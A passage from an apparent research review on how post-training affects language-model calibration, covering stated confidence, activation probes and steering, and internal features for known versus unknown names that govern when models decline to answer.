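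The two results don't necessarily conflict. The SFT loss encourages calibration on the fine-tuning data, which may be quite different from exam questions. The example responses may also confidently state facts that the student model hasn't learned. Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation: fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse, and diverse features are theoretically linked to good calibration on unfamiliar data. They reduced the miscalibration with label smoothing, in which the training target gives a little probability to every token instead of all of it to the observed one. Accuracy hardly changed, but label smoothing improved calibration less in smaller Llama 3 models.

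Tuned models usually receive questions in a chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The template adds to their overconfidence, but on average most of the increase comes from the changes to the weights. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. On average, tuning alone added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.066, 0.118 and 0.167 in the three conditions. These values count all four options, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

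### Overconfidence in answers labelled as the model's own

Tuned models' confidence in an answer also depends on whether the chat template attributes it to the model or the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. When it appeared in the assistant's turn, confidence was 15.8 percentage points higher on average and ECE was 0.098 higher. The gap also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options. It was smaller for GPT-5.2, at 7.6 points. On MMLU, the effect was generally larger when the models stated their confidence in words.

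If these models mainly tended to agree with the user, they would have been more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats any answer it appears to have produced as likely to be correct, since it would otherwise have answered differently.

However, models' higher confidence in answers placed in the assistant's turn is not evidence that they recognize their own answers. On MMLU, the researchers placed each of the four options there, including options the model would never have chosen. The model's confidence in the four options should sum to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, it summed to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The label raised confidence whether or not the answer was right, which makes the model's confidence a worse guide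 to what it knows. The practical remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking about it.

It isn't clear that post-training created this bias, because the comparison depends on chat turns and did not include base models. But post-training does supply the means for it, because the chat template marks which tokens the model wrote and which came from someone else. Kadavath and colleagues noted that a plain language model usually has no explicit way to tell them apart.

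### Whether the information survives

An overconfident model may still have the information that its base model had. Kadavath and colleagues tested an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and found it badly calibrated. They then raised its temperature to 2.5, which divides the log-odds between answers by 2.5. With two options, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.71. The same temperature largely repaired its calibration on three tests.

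Rescaling a model's confidence by a single number adds no information about which questions it will get wrong. If this repairs calibration across several tests, the differences in confidence between questions must already have been informative, and post-training had mainly stretched the scale. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in response bias than a loss of sensitivity.

The reweighting formula from the previous section shows when a temperature correction should work. Suppose the reward advantage of answer a over answer b is proportional to the base model's log-odds for a over b, so that R(a) − R(b) = k · ln[p₀(a)/p₀(b)]. Training then multiplies all log-odds by 1 + k/β, and a temperature of 1 + k/β undoes this exactly. A temperature of 2.5 would correspond to k/β = 1.5. But if some answers earn more reward for unrelated reasons, perhaps because they sound helpful,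 training shifts the log-odds of each pair by a different amount, and no single temperature can correct them all. Kadavath and colleagues similarly warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature could not correct. Their assistant dates from 2022, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

Measures that ignore the scale of the confidences give more direct evidence. One such measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 expected by chance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions still help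 predict which answers are right, so tuned models keep at least some information about correctness.

This information may be hard to reach, though. If a tuned model gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and another 0.999, its probabilities still distinguish them, but 50 samples will usually all agree in both cases, so someone who sees only the model's text can't tell the two apart. Temperature scaling is also a correction from outside the model, and choosing the temperature requires questions with known answers. Hu and colleagues object that each task needs its own set of such questions, although the 2022 result suggests that one temperature may sometimes work for several tasks.

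Hu and colleagues instead averaged the weights of each tuned model with those of its base model. An equal mixture of the two Gemma-3-12B models had an ECE of 0.27 on MMLU-Pro, between the base model's 0.02 and the tuned model's 0.53, and its accuracy of 44.1% was higher than either's. However, instruction following fell from 77.1% to 47.5%, and the score on a test of toxic text was also much lower. The method is useful, but the results are weak evidence about what the tuned model retains, because half of each averaged weight comes from the base model.

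The base model already produces calibrated answer probabilities, and post-training distorts them, apparently without erasing all the information behind them. Neither the hypothesis that post-training creates self-monitoring nor the hypothesis that it unlocks it describes this case well.

### Whether calibration involves any monitoring

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they have anything to do with self-monitoring. Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes across a set of answers, so even a model that gives every answer the same confidence can be well calibrated if that confidence matches its overall accuracy.

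Base models do better than this. In the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, the models' confidence varied from question to question, and their more confident answers were right more often. A general sense of question difficulty wouldn't be enough to explain this, because the base models differed widely in accuracy on the same questions, yet nearly all were well calibrated. If they had all relied on the same estimate of difficulty, the weak ones would have been overconfident or the strong ones underconfident. Each model's confidence therefore tracks something about that model.

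But this can happen without any process that observes the model's state. When a network has stored no clear answer, its probability spreads over several candidates. That spread is the uncertainty, and nothing in the network has to read it. The researcher has to draw 50 samples to see it, and each sample may be worded confidently. By this report's definition, the probabilities are at most a minimal case of self-monitoring, because they depend on the model's knowledge but don't by themselves lead it to hedge or decline.

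The theory does imply something closer to monitoring, because the adjustments would be easy to learn only if the network could estimate what it will answer before it writes the first token. The experiment with added weights supports this only in part. When the model answers in a short phrase, predicting its answers is almost the same task as answering, so success is weak evidence. Success is more informative when the model answers in sentences, but in both cases the added weights were trained on 50 samples for each of thousands of questions, and they may have learned to make a prediction that the base model never makes. To show that the base model uses such an estimate, researchers would have to find it in the activations, change it and check that the answer probabilities change to match.

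Another reason for caution is that the probabilities depend on wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, note that a model may give quite different distributions of answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" When they sampled one answer from each of six wordings instead of six answers from one wording, the measured uncertainty better predicted whether the answer was right, and accuracy did not fall. A model can still be calibrated on average, because overconfidence on some wordings can offset underconfidence on others. But the model's knowledge of Balfour's successor is the same under both wordings, so a process that monitored this knowledge should give nearly the same confidence for each.

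## Confidence stated in words

When an assistant writes "I am 80% sure", the model chooses the "80" as it does any other word, by computing a probability for each number it could write and picking one. It makes this prediction separately from its prediction of the answer, so the stated confidence can differ from the answer probability, which is the probability the model gives to the answer itself. For example, a model might give "nitrogen" a probability of 0.6 and then write "95%" because high numbers are common in statements of confidence.

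Pretraining encourages calibrated answer probabilities, but it does much less to train a model to state its own confidence accurately. A forum user's "I'm 80% sure" reflects what that user knew, so a base model trained on such statements could have calibrated answer probabilities and still state its confidence inaccurately.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found this gap within a single model. They asked six base models to judge each of the four options in MMLU questions. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE was 0.03 when they used its probability of the word "true" as its confidence, and 0.17 when they asked it to write a percentage. For the other five base models, the written percentages had ECEs from 0.35 to 0.52.

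### What post-training does to the stated number

Post-training usually raises stated confidence, but whether this improves calibration depends on which answers the model has to rate. In the MMLU experiment, the tuned version had a higher ECE than the base version in all six pairs. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base and instruct pairs on three multiple-choice tests. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, but its ECE fell in six. The ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine.

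The two studies don't really conflict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the models rate every option, and three quarters of the options were wrong, so extra confidence mostly added error. Proskurina and colleagues had each model rate only the answer it had chosen, which was right between 57% and 85% of the time. Several base models stated far too little confidence in these answers, so a higher number often came closer to the truth. The results for Llama-3.1-8B make this clear:

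| Test | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 0.330 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Instruct | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.085 |
| MMLU | Base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.166 |
| MMLU | Instruct | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.237 |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 70.8% | 46.8% | 0.240 |
| CommonsenseQA | Instruct | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.159 |

In every row, the ECE is almost exactly the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The base model's average confidence is a little under 50% on all three tests and the instruct model's is a little over 90%, although some tests are much harder than others. Post-training has raised the typical stated confidence, which is a change in response bias. The table gives no sign that the instruct model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

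One possible cause is the reward used in RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not the responses were correct.

*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports that on grade-school mathematics problems the ECE was 0.65 for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and 0.28 for the instruct version. This seems to show RLHF improving calibration, though probably the calibration of token probabilities rather than of stated confidence. Cataneo calls this "intrinsic calibration" without defining the confidence behind it, but the paper's internal measure of confidence is token probability, and it contrasts intrinsic calibration with the way stated confidence responds to outside hints.

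They therefore belong with the results on answer probabilities, where post-training usually increased the error. Even where the error fell, the improvement may have little to do with monitoring. If a model's confidence were 0.9 on every problem and tuning raised its accuracy from 25% to 62%, the ECE would fall from 0.65 to 0.28 although the confidence never changed.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

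A model whose stated confidence is poor may still have better information internally. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In one prompt they asked only for an answer, and in another they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100, without solving the problem, how confident it was that it could solve it.

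They had the model answer each question 50 times and measured its accuracy on that question as the share of correct answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the answer-only prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at r = 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

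A separate probe on the rating prompt could predict the number the model would state, explaining up to 85% of the variance on new questions, compared with 55% for the accuracy probe. But the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

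Perpendicular probes can still give correlated outputs if the activations along their directions rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and retrained the stated-confidence probe. The retrained probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power, so most of what determines the stated number is separate from what predicts accuracy.

The result depends somewhat on the method. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as a difference between averages, such as high-accuracy minus low-accuracy questions, the cosine reached +0.26 under the rating prompt. When the model was asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They attribute the reversal to reasoning that interferes with the rating. However, the model was asked for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before it had written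 anything. Written reasoning therefore can't be the cause, though being asked to do both tasks may matter.

Miao and Ungar call overconfidence a failure of readout because the model's activations contain a good estimate of its accuracy, but the process that writes the confidence number doesn't use it. On this view, developers need to connect that estimate to the model's stated confidence rather than teach the model what it knows.

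To show that this is possible, they used the accuracy probe to set the model's stated confidence. They first told the model, in various ways, how sure to be. They then built a steering vector by contrasting its activations when it stated more than 75% confidence with those when it stated less than 25% on the same question. Adding the vector raised the stated number and subtracting it lowered it. For each new question, they took a target from the probe and chose the steering strength that would on average produce that number. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

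The improvement is large, but the monitoring is done by the probe, which learned from correctness labels that the researchers supplied. Steering only makes the model's stated confidence match the probe's estimate. It could do the same with an accurate estimate from any other source, including a program that judged how hard the problem looked. Miao and Ungar did not compare their probe with a classifier that saw only the text, so the probe may partly be detecting how hard the question looks, rather than anything specific to the model.

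Miao and Ungar also added the base models' steering vectors to the instruct models. Llama's average stated confidence, normally 87.8%, ranged from 11.4% to 95.8% depending on how strongly they added the vector, and the other two models' stated confidence also changed. The instruct models evidently still use the base models' direction for stating confidence. But the experiment transferred only the direction for the stated number, not the one for accuracy, so it can't show that post-training left the underlying signal in place, as they suggest it did.

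Other evidence makes it plausible that the information survives. Du and colleagues copied internal states from a base model processing true statements into its tuned version processing false ones, and this almost always shifted the tuned model's judgement towards "true". Copying in the other direction often failed. Apparently, the tuned model can still use what the base model encodes about facts, and has also added representations of its own.

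### How a stated confidence forms

In some models, the confidence a model states depends on more than a habit of sounding sure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which rated its confidence in an answer already in the prompt. Its ratings were reasonably good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

They traced where the rating comes from. A line break and a request for a rating follow the answer. The request ends with a colon, and the model writes its rating after it. Steering the activations at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon had the most effect in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the position just after the line break had no effect. Activations at one position cannot depend on later text, so the model had stored something relevant to its confidence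 before it reached the request.

To check that the stored information was about confidence and not about the particular answer, the researchers moved the state at the line break from one question to another. A state from a question with a low confidence rating lowered the rating of a question that normally received a high one. States from questions with similar ratings did not have this effect. The stored states also accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could not explain, so the model wasn't simply converting the probability of its answer into a percentage.

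These results are compatible with those of Miao and Ungar, who mostly asked for a rating before the model had answered. Once a model has written an answer, it can assess how well the answer fits the question. But Kumaran and colleagues did not compare base and tuned versions, so their experiments don't show when the mechanism arose.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a small group of components that raise a model's stated confidence whether or not its answer is right. Changing only ten of them greatly improved calibration. So a model could assess its answer usefully and still add a constant upward bias when it states its confidence. All the models in that study were instruction-tuned, and the paper proposes comparing them with earlier checkpoints to see whether post-training created these components.

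### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If the main problem is readout, training should be able to fix it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The average correlation between the models' predictions and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

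The rise exaggerates the effect of training because the method of measurement also changed. The untrained models wrote their confidence as a percentage, whereas the researchers read the trained models' confidence from a linear probe on the last layer. Separating the two effects would require a probe on the untrained models, and Miao and Ungar's results suggest that such a probe might already do well. The trained models could also no longer answer the questions, so they were not assistants that had learned to report their confidence.

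Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, measured stated confidence both before and after training. They sampled ten answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and counted how many agreed with the most common one. They then converted this count into a confidence target for training. If answers with nine votes out of ten were right 70% of the time, for example, the model learned to state about 70% for such questions. On new grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and the ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement was in the stated confidence.

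Such training failed in a smaller experiment, reported in Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Before training, the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on its activations reached 0.837. Cacioli registered the method and success criteria in advance. The training targets came from how many of ten sampled answers were correct, and the plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right. After training, the AUROC had fallen to 0.509 and accuracy had dropped by 7.6 points, so the project should have stopped under the registered criteria.

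The filter had removed nearly every example of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95%. Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, including those the model usually got wrong, and the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so learning the format can't explain the gain.

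This rescue was not part of the registered plan, and it used one model and one training run. The trained model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77.1% of the time when it wrote 95%. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so training changed the answers as well as the confidence. Still, the confidence it stated after training carried less information about correctness than the probe had found before training, so the training didn't need to create new self-knowledge to produce this result.

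Reinforcement learning has a related difficulty because it can reward only the numbers a model writes. If the model writes 95% nearly every time, there are few chances to compare the reward for 95% with the reward for 40%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses supervised training to change the range of values the model states before reinforcement learning begins.

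### What the trained confidence tracks

A model can learn to predict its accuracy in two quite different ways. It can assess how settled its own answer is, or it can learn from the training labels which kinds of question it tends to get right. Yax and colleagues measured how settled an answer is with what they call output consistency. If p_j is the probability of option j, M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, then

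consistency = 1 − H/ln M,  where H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest equally. Its consistency is 0.82 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.95 if that option is right and less than 0.02 if it is wrong. Confidence that tracks consistency will therefore be too high whenever the model is firmly mistaken.

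On most unfamiliar topics, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For the trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even on the many questions where it did much worse because it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.99, but the test was easy multiplication that closely resembled the training problems. When models trained on arithmetic faced medical or academic questions, their confidence again followed consistency.

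The models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions similar to the training ones. Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to looking inward, and tracking accuracy to an outside observer learning someone's track record.

Consistency measures how concentrated the answer probabilities are, and those probabilities exist before this training. To test whether the probe simply picked them up at the last layer, where the network turns its state into probabilities, Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still tracked consistency, so the information is available well before the output.

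Another experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also suggests that consistency supplies most of the useful information. They trained one version of the model to state its raw consistency, without adjusting the targets for how often such answers were right. Omitting the adjustment made no significant difference to AUROC but raised the ECE by 0.27. The model had therefore learned which answers to doubt from its own consistency and used the correctness labels to put its confidence on the right scale.

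### How far the training transfers

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether training transfers to new subjects and to a new kind of confidence judgement, in which the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. If a single sense of certainty produces both the rating and the choice, training on one should improve the other.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, then tested its stated confidence on three unfamiliar sets of questions. The table gives the AUROC of its confidence ratings after each kind of training.

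| New questions | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings transferred to new subjects, but the average gain in AUROC was 0.05, compared with 0.17 on familiar ones. Calibration improved less reliably. ECE fell for medicine and law but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. That test targets common misconceptions, where a model may be consistently wrong, so confidence learned from consistency is likely to do badly there.

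Training on choices didn't improve the ratings, and training on ratings didn't reliably improve the choices. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines rather than two ways of expressing one signal. But the targets for both tasks came from the same consistency scores, so the model could be using one signal for both tasks and learning a separate way to turn it into each kind of output. Training on both tasks improved ratings in GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, though it made Llama slightly worse at choosing.

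### An inherited signal and a learned report

Stated confidence fits the mixed position, in which pretraining supplies a signal and later training connects it to the model's words. A probe of a base model can find information about its accuracy, and trained confidence relies heavily on the spread of the answer probabilities, which are already well calibrated in base models. The model still has to learn the connection, which can be quite narrow, since it failed to transfer between ratings and choices.

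Assistant training is neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection. Yax and colleagues trained ten models, including the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the predictions of both base models improved. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B, which had been through assistant training, stated near-maximum confidence on almost everything. Ordinary post-training does reliably raise the confidence that models state.

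At least one large base model seems to have a partial connection without any such training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to rate all four options, a constant rating of 25% would have earned a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored a better 0.141 with its written percentages, so they must have carried some information about which options were right. The other five base models scored between 0.32 and 0.45. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.25 in its chat format, worse than the constant rating. A general rise in confidence could produce that score even if the ratings were as informative as before, but here post-training clearly made a usable report worse instead of unlocking a better one.

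## Recognising which names the model knows facts about

A model can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer. For example, an assistant should decline a question about the invented chemist Orla Venncastle but answer one about Marie Curie. To do this, the model needs some signal of whether it has any facts to retrieve, ideally before it starts writing. Base models have such a signal for names, but it is less certain how far an assistant's declining depends on it.

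### Early tests on base models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a base model can judge an answer it has just given. They sampled an answer, put it in a new prompt with the question, and asked the model whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model assigned to "(A)" P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for most answers. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

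The examples involved no training and mainly improved calibration, not AUROC. The base model could therefore already distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, and the examples mostly helped it scale its confidence correctly.

Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to predict, before answering, whether it would succeed. They added a new output for P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, and trained it together with all the model's weights. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that was right as the target. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. The training transferred only partly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.62 on grade-school mathematics problems and 0.61 on a story-completion test.

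Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a predictor like this learns only which questions are hard for any model. They compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so at least part of what they learned was specific to the model.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal already present in the model. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the base versions of Gemma 2 complete facts about them, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. This method sorts names by what the model can recall rather than by how famous they are, though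 lucky guesses cause some errors.

They then searched the model's activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ a_j d_j

Here x is the state, d_j is a direction in the dictionary, a_j is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero a_j, so the SAE learns to represent each state with few directions. The SAE in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) represents a state of 2,048 numbers with 50 out of 32,768 directions. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can name. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE learns its directions without labels. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had trained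 on the base model's activations over pretraining text, so neither the model nor the SAE was trained to separate known names from unknown ones.

The labels came in only when they chose among the features. For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of unknown names and of known names, and took the difference:

separation = f_unknown − f_known

If a feature is active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones, its separation score is 0.6. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four. They found a feature for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the known-name feature on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

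Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between these features and token probabilities in general web text. This suggests that the features don't just reflect how predictable a name's tokens are, even though famous names are easier to predict. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-name feature on 6%, so the signal is useful but far from perfect.

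### Steering the assistant with a base-model feature

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines questions about unknown names because its developers included examples of declining in its post-training data. To test whether this behaviour could draw on the base model's features, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They added the unknown-name feature's direction to the residual stream, from the end of the name to the end of the prompt, and the model declined almost every question. When they edited the weights so that no component could write in that direction, it declined much less often than normal.

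The known-name feature had the opposite effect, though a weaker one. The chat model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the researchers added this feature. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that chat training had repurposed a mechanism from pretraining. Their experiment shows that the chat model responds to a direction from the base model. However, the added vector was about twice as large as the residual stream at that point, and adding such a large vector can have effects that the feature never has in normal use.

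### What the feature does in the base model

There is better evidence that the signal has a use before any assistant training. Language models recall facts with the help of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When a prompt mentions the song "Boombastic", some heads in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B copy associations such as "reggae" and "Jamaican" from the title to the position where the model writes its next word. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

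When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to the last token of a known name, the heads attended to the name less. When they added the known-name feature to an unknown name, the heads attended to it more. The unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B, it did so in only one, but the second-best unknown-name feature did so in nine.

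Changing the feature changes how the base model looks up facts, so the model probably uses this information rather than only encoding it. This result also fits the earlier argument that predicting text requires some sense of whether a name is familiar. The base model therefore has a signal that tracks its own knowledge and affects its processing, even though it does not habitually say "I don't know".

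When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B directly, "Are you sure you know the movie...?", it favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the known-name and unknown-name features shifted its preference in the expected direction, but the known-name feature had only a slight effect. The same information can apparently have a large influence on fact retrieval but little on the model's direct reports of what it knows.

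### A default response that a known name switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, declines to answer. They built a replacement for part of the network out of 30 million features, traced which features contributed to the first word of a response, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

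When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this response. The group was switched on by features that are active in nearly any chat between a user and an assistant, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibited the group, and Haiku answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport.

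This mechanism also explains one kind of hallucination. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-name features, which suppressed the default even though the model lacked the particular fact. Inhibiting those features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. The signal tracks whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer a given question about it.

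Without the chat format, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues describe this as the model operating as a base model, but it still had the tuned model's weights. The example shows that the default depends on the chat format, so post-training is its likely source, but they did not look for the circuit in the actual base model. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question.

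Not every assistant seems to decline by default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten tuned models from five families. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an admission of ignorance. The difference between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers shifted the difference towards answering, and later ones shifted it back, often by too little.

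The two accounts may not conflict, because the questions were different. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions about passages that lacked the necessary information. Such questions can contain many familiar names, which might switch off a default refusal as Karpathy's name did. A small classifier trained on the activations of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models themselves at deciding whether to answer, so the models had information that they failed to use.

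### Tests at natural strengths

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the original finding. Che and Li first reproduced the finding in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The known-name feature distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-name feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised the share of 400 questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

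They then set the unknown-name feature at the end of the name to a high value that it sometimes reaches on ordinary text. The rate of declining rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. It rose by 12 points when they set the feature to the much higher value that the original steering produced. A direction for refusing instructions did have a large effect within its natural range, so the method can detect such effects.

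Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown names. The chat version of Gemma declined 28 points more often when the name was unknown, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B declined 45 points more often. Che and Li measured how much of this gap appeared when they gave a known-name question the value from an unknown-name question, and how much disappeared when they did the reverse. They tested the two published features and also a direction equal to the difference between the average activations for unknown and known names.

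| Value swapped | Share of gap created | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama | 89% | 7% |

No single feature had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. The broader directions did much better, but in different ways. In Llama, putting the value from an unknown name into a known-name question made the model decline nearly as often as it would for an unknown name, yet replacing that value in an unknown-name question hardly helped it answer. Other components may carry the same information and compensate when one source changes.

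Another experiment suggests that the information is present but spread out. Models answer questions about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* more accurately when the prompt gives its full name instead of "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs of common and rare names, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it.

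Researchers have reached a similar conclusion about individual neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025) used a sparse classifier to identify neurons that signal hallucination. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict hallucinations and that suppressing them affects accuracy. But these neurons were samples from a larger group of correlated neurons, and no set worked across all three question datasets.

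Che and Li's results weaken the claim that chat training connected this particular feature to declining to answer. The results don't show that the base model lacks a familiarity signal, and Che and Li did not retest the feature's effect on attention. Their broader directions come from tuned models, so these directions can't show whether tuned models inherited the signal behind declining from their base models. A better test would calculate the direction in the base model and insert its natural values into the tuned one.

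### What post-training keeps and what it adds

Comparisons of base and tuned models show that post-training leaves the way they store facts almost unchanged. Du and colleagues copied internal states from true statements into false ones, one layer and position at a time, and recorded which copies moved the model's judgement towards "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps for the base and instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Base and tuned models also largely share the neurons that regulate how spread out the output probabilities are, so these neurons can't explain why tuned models are more confident.

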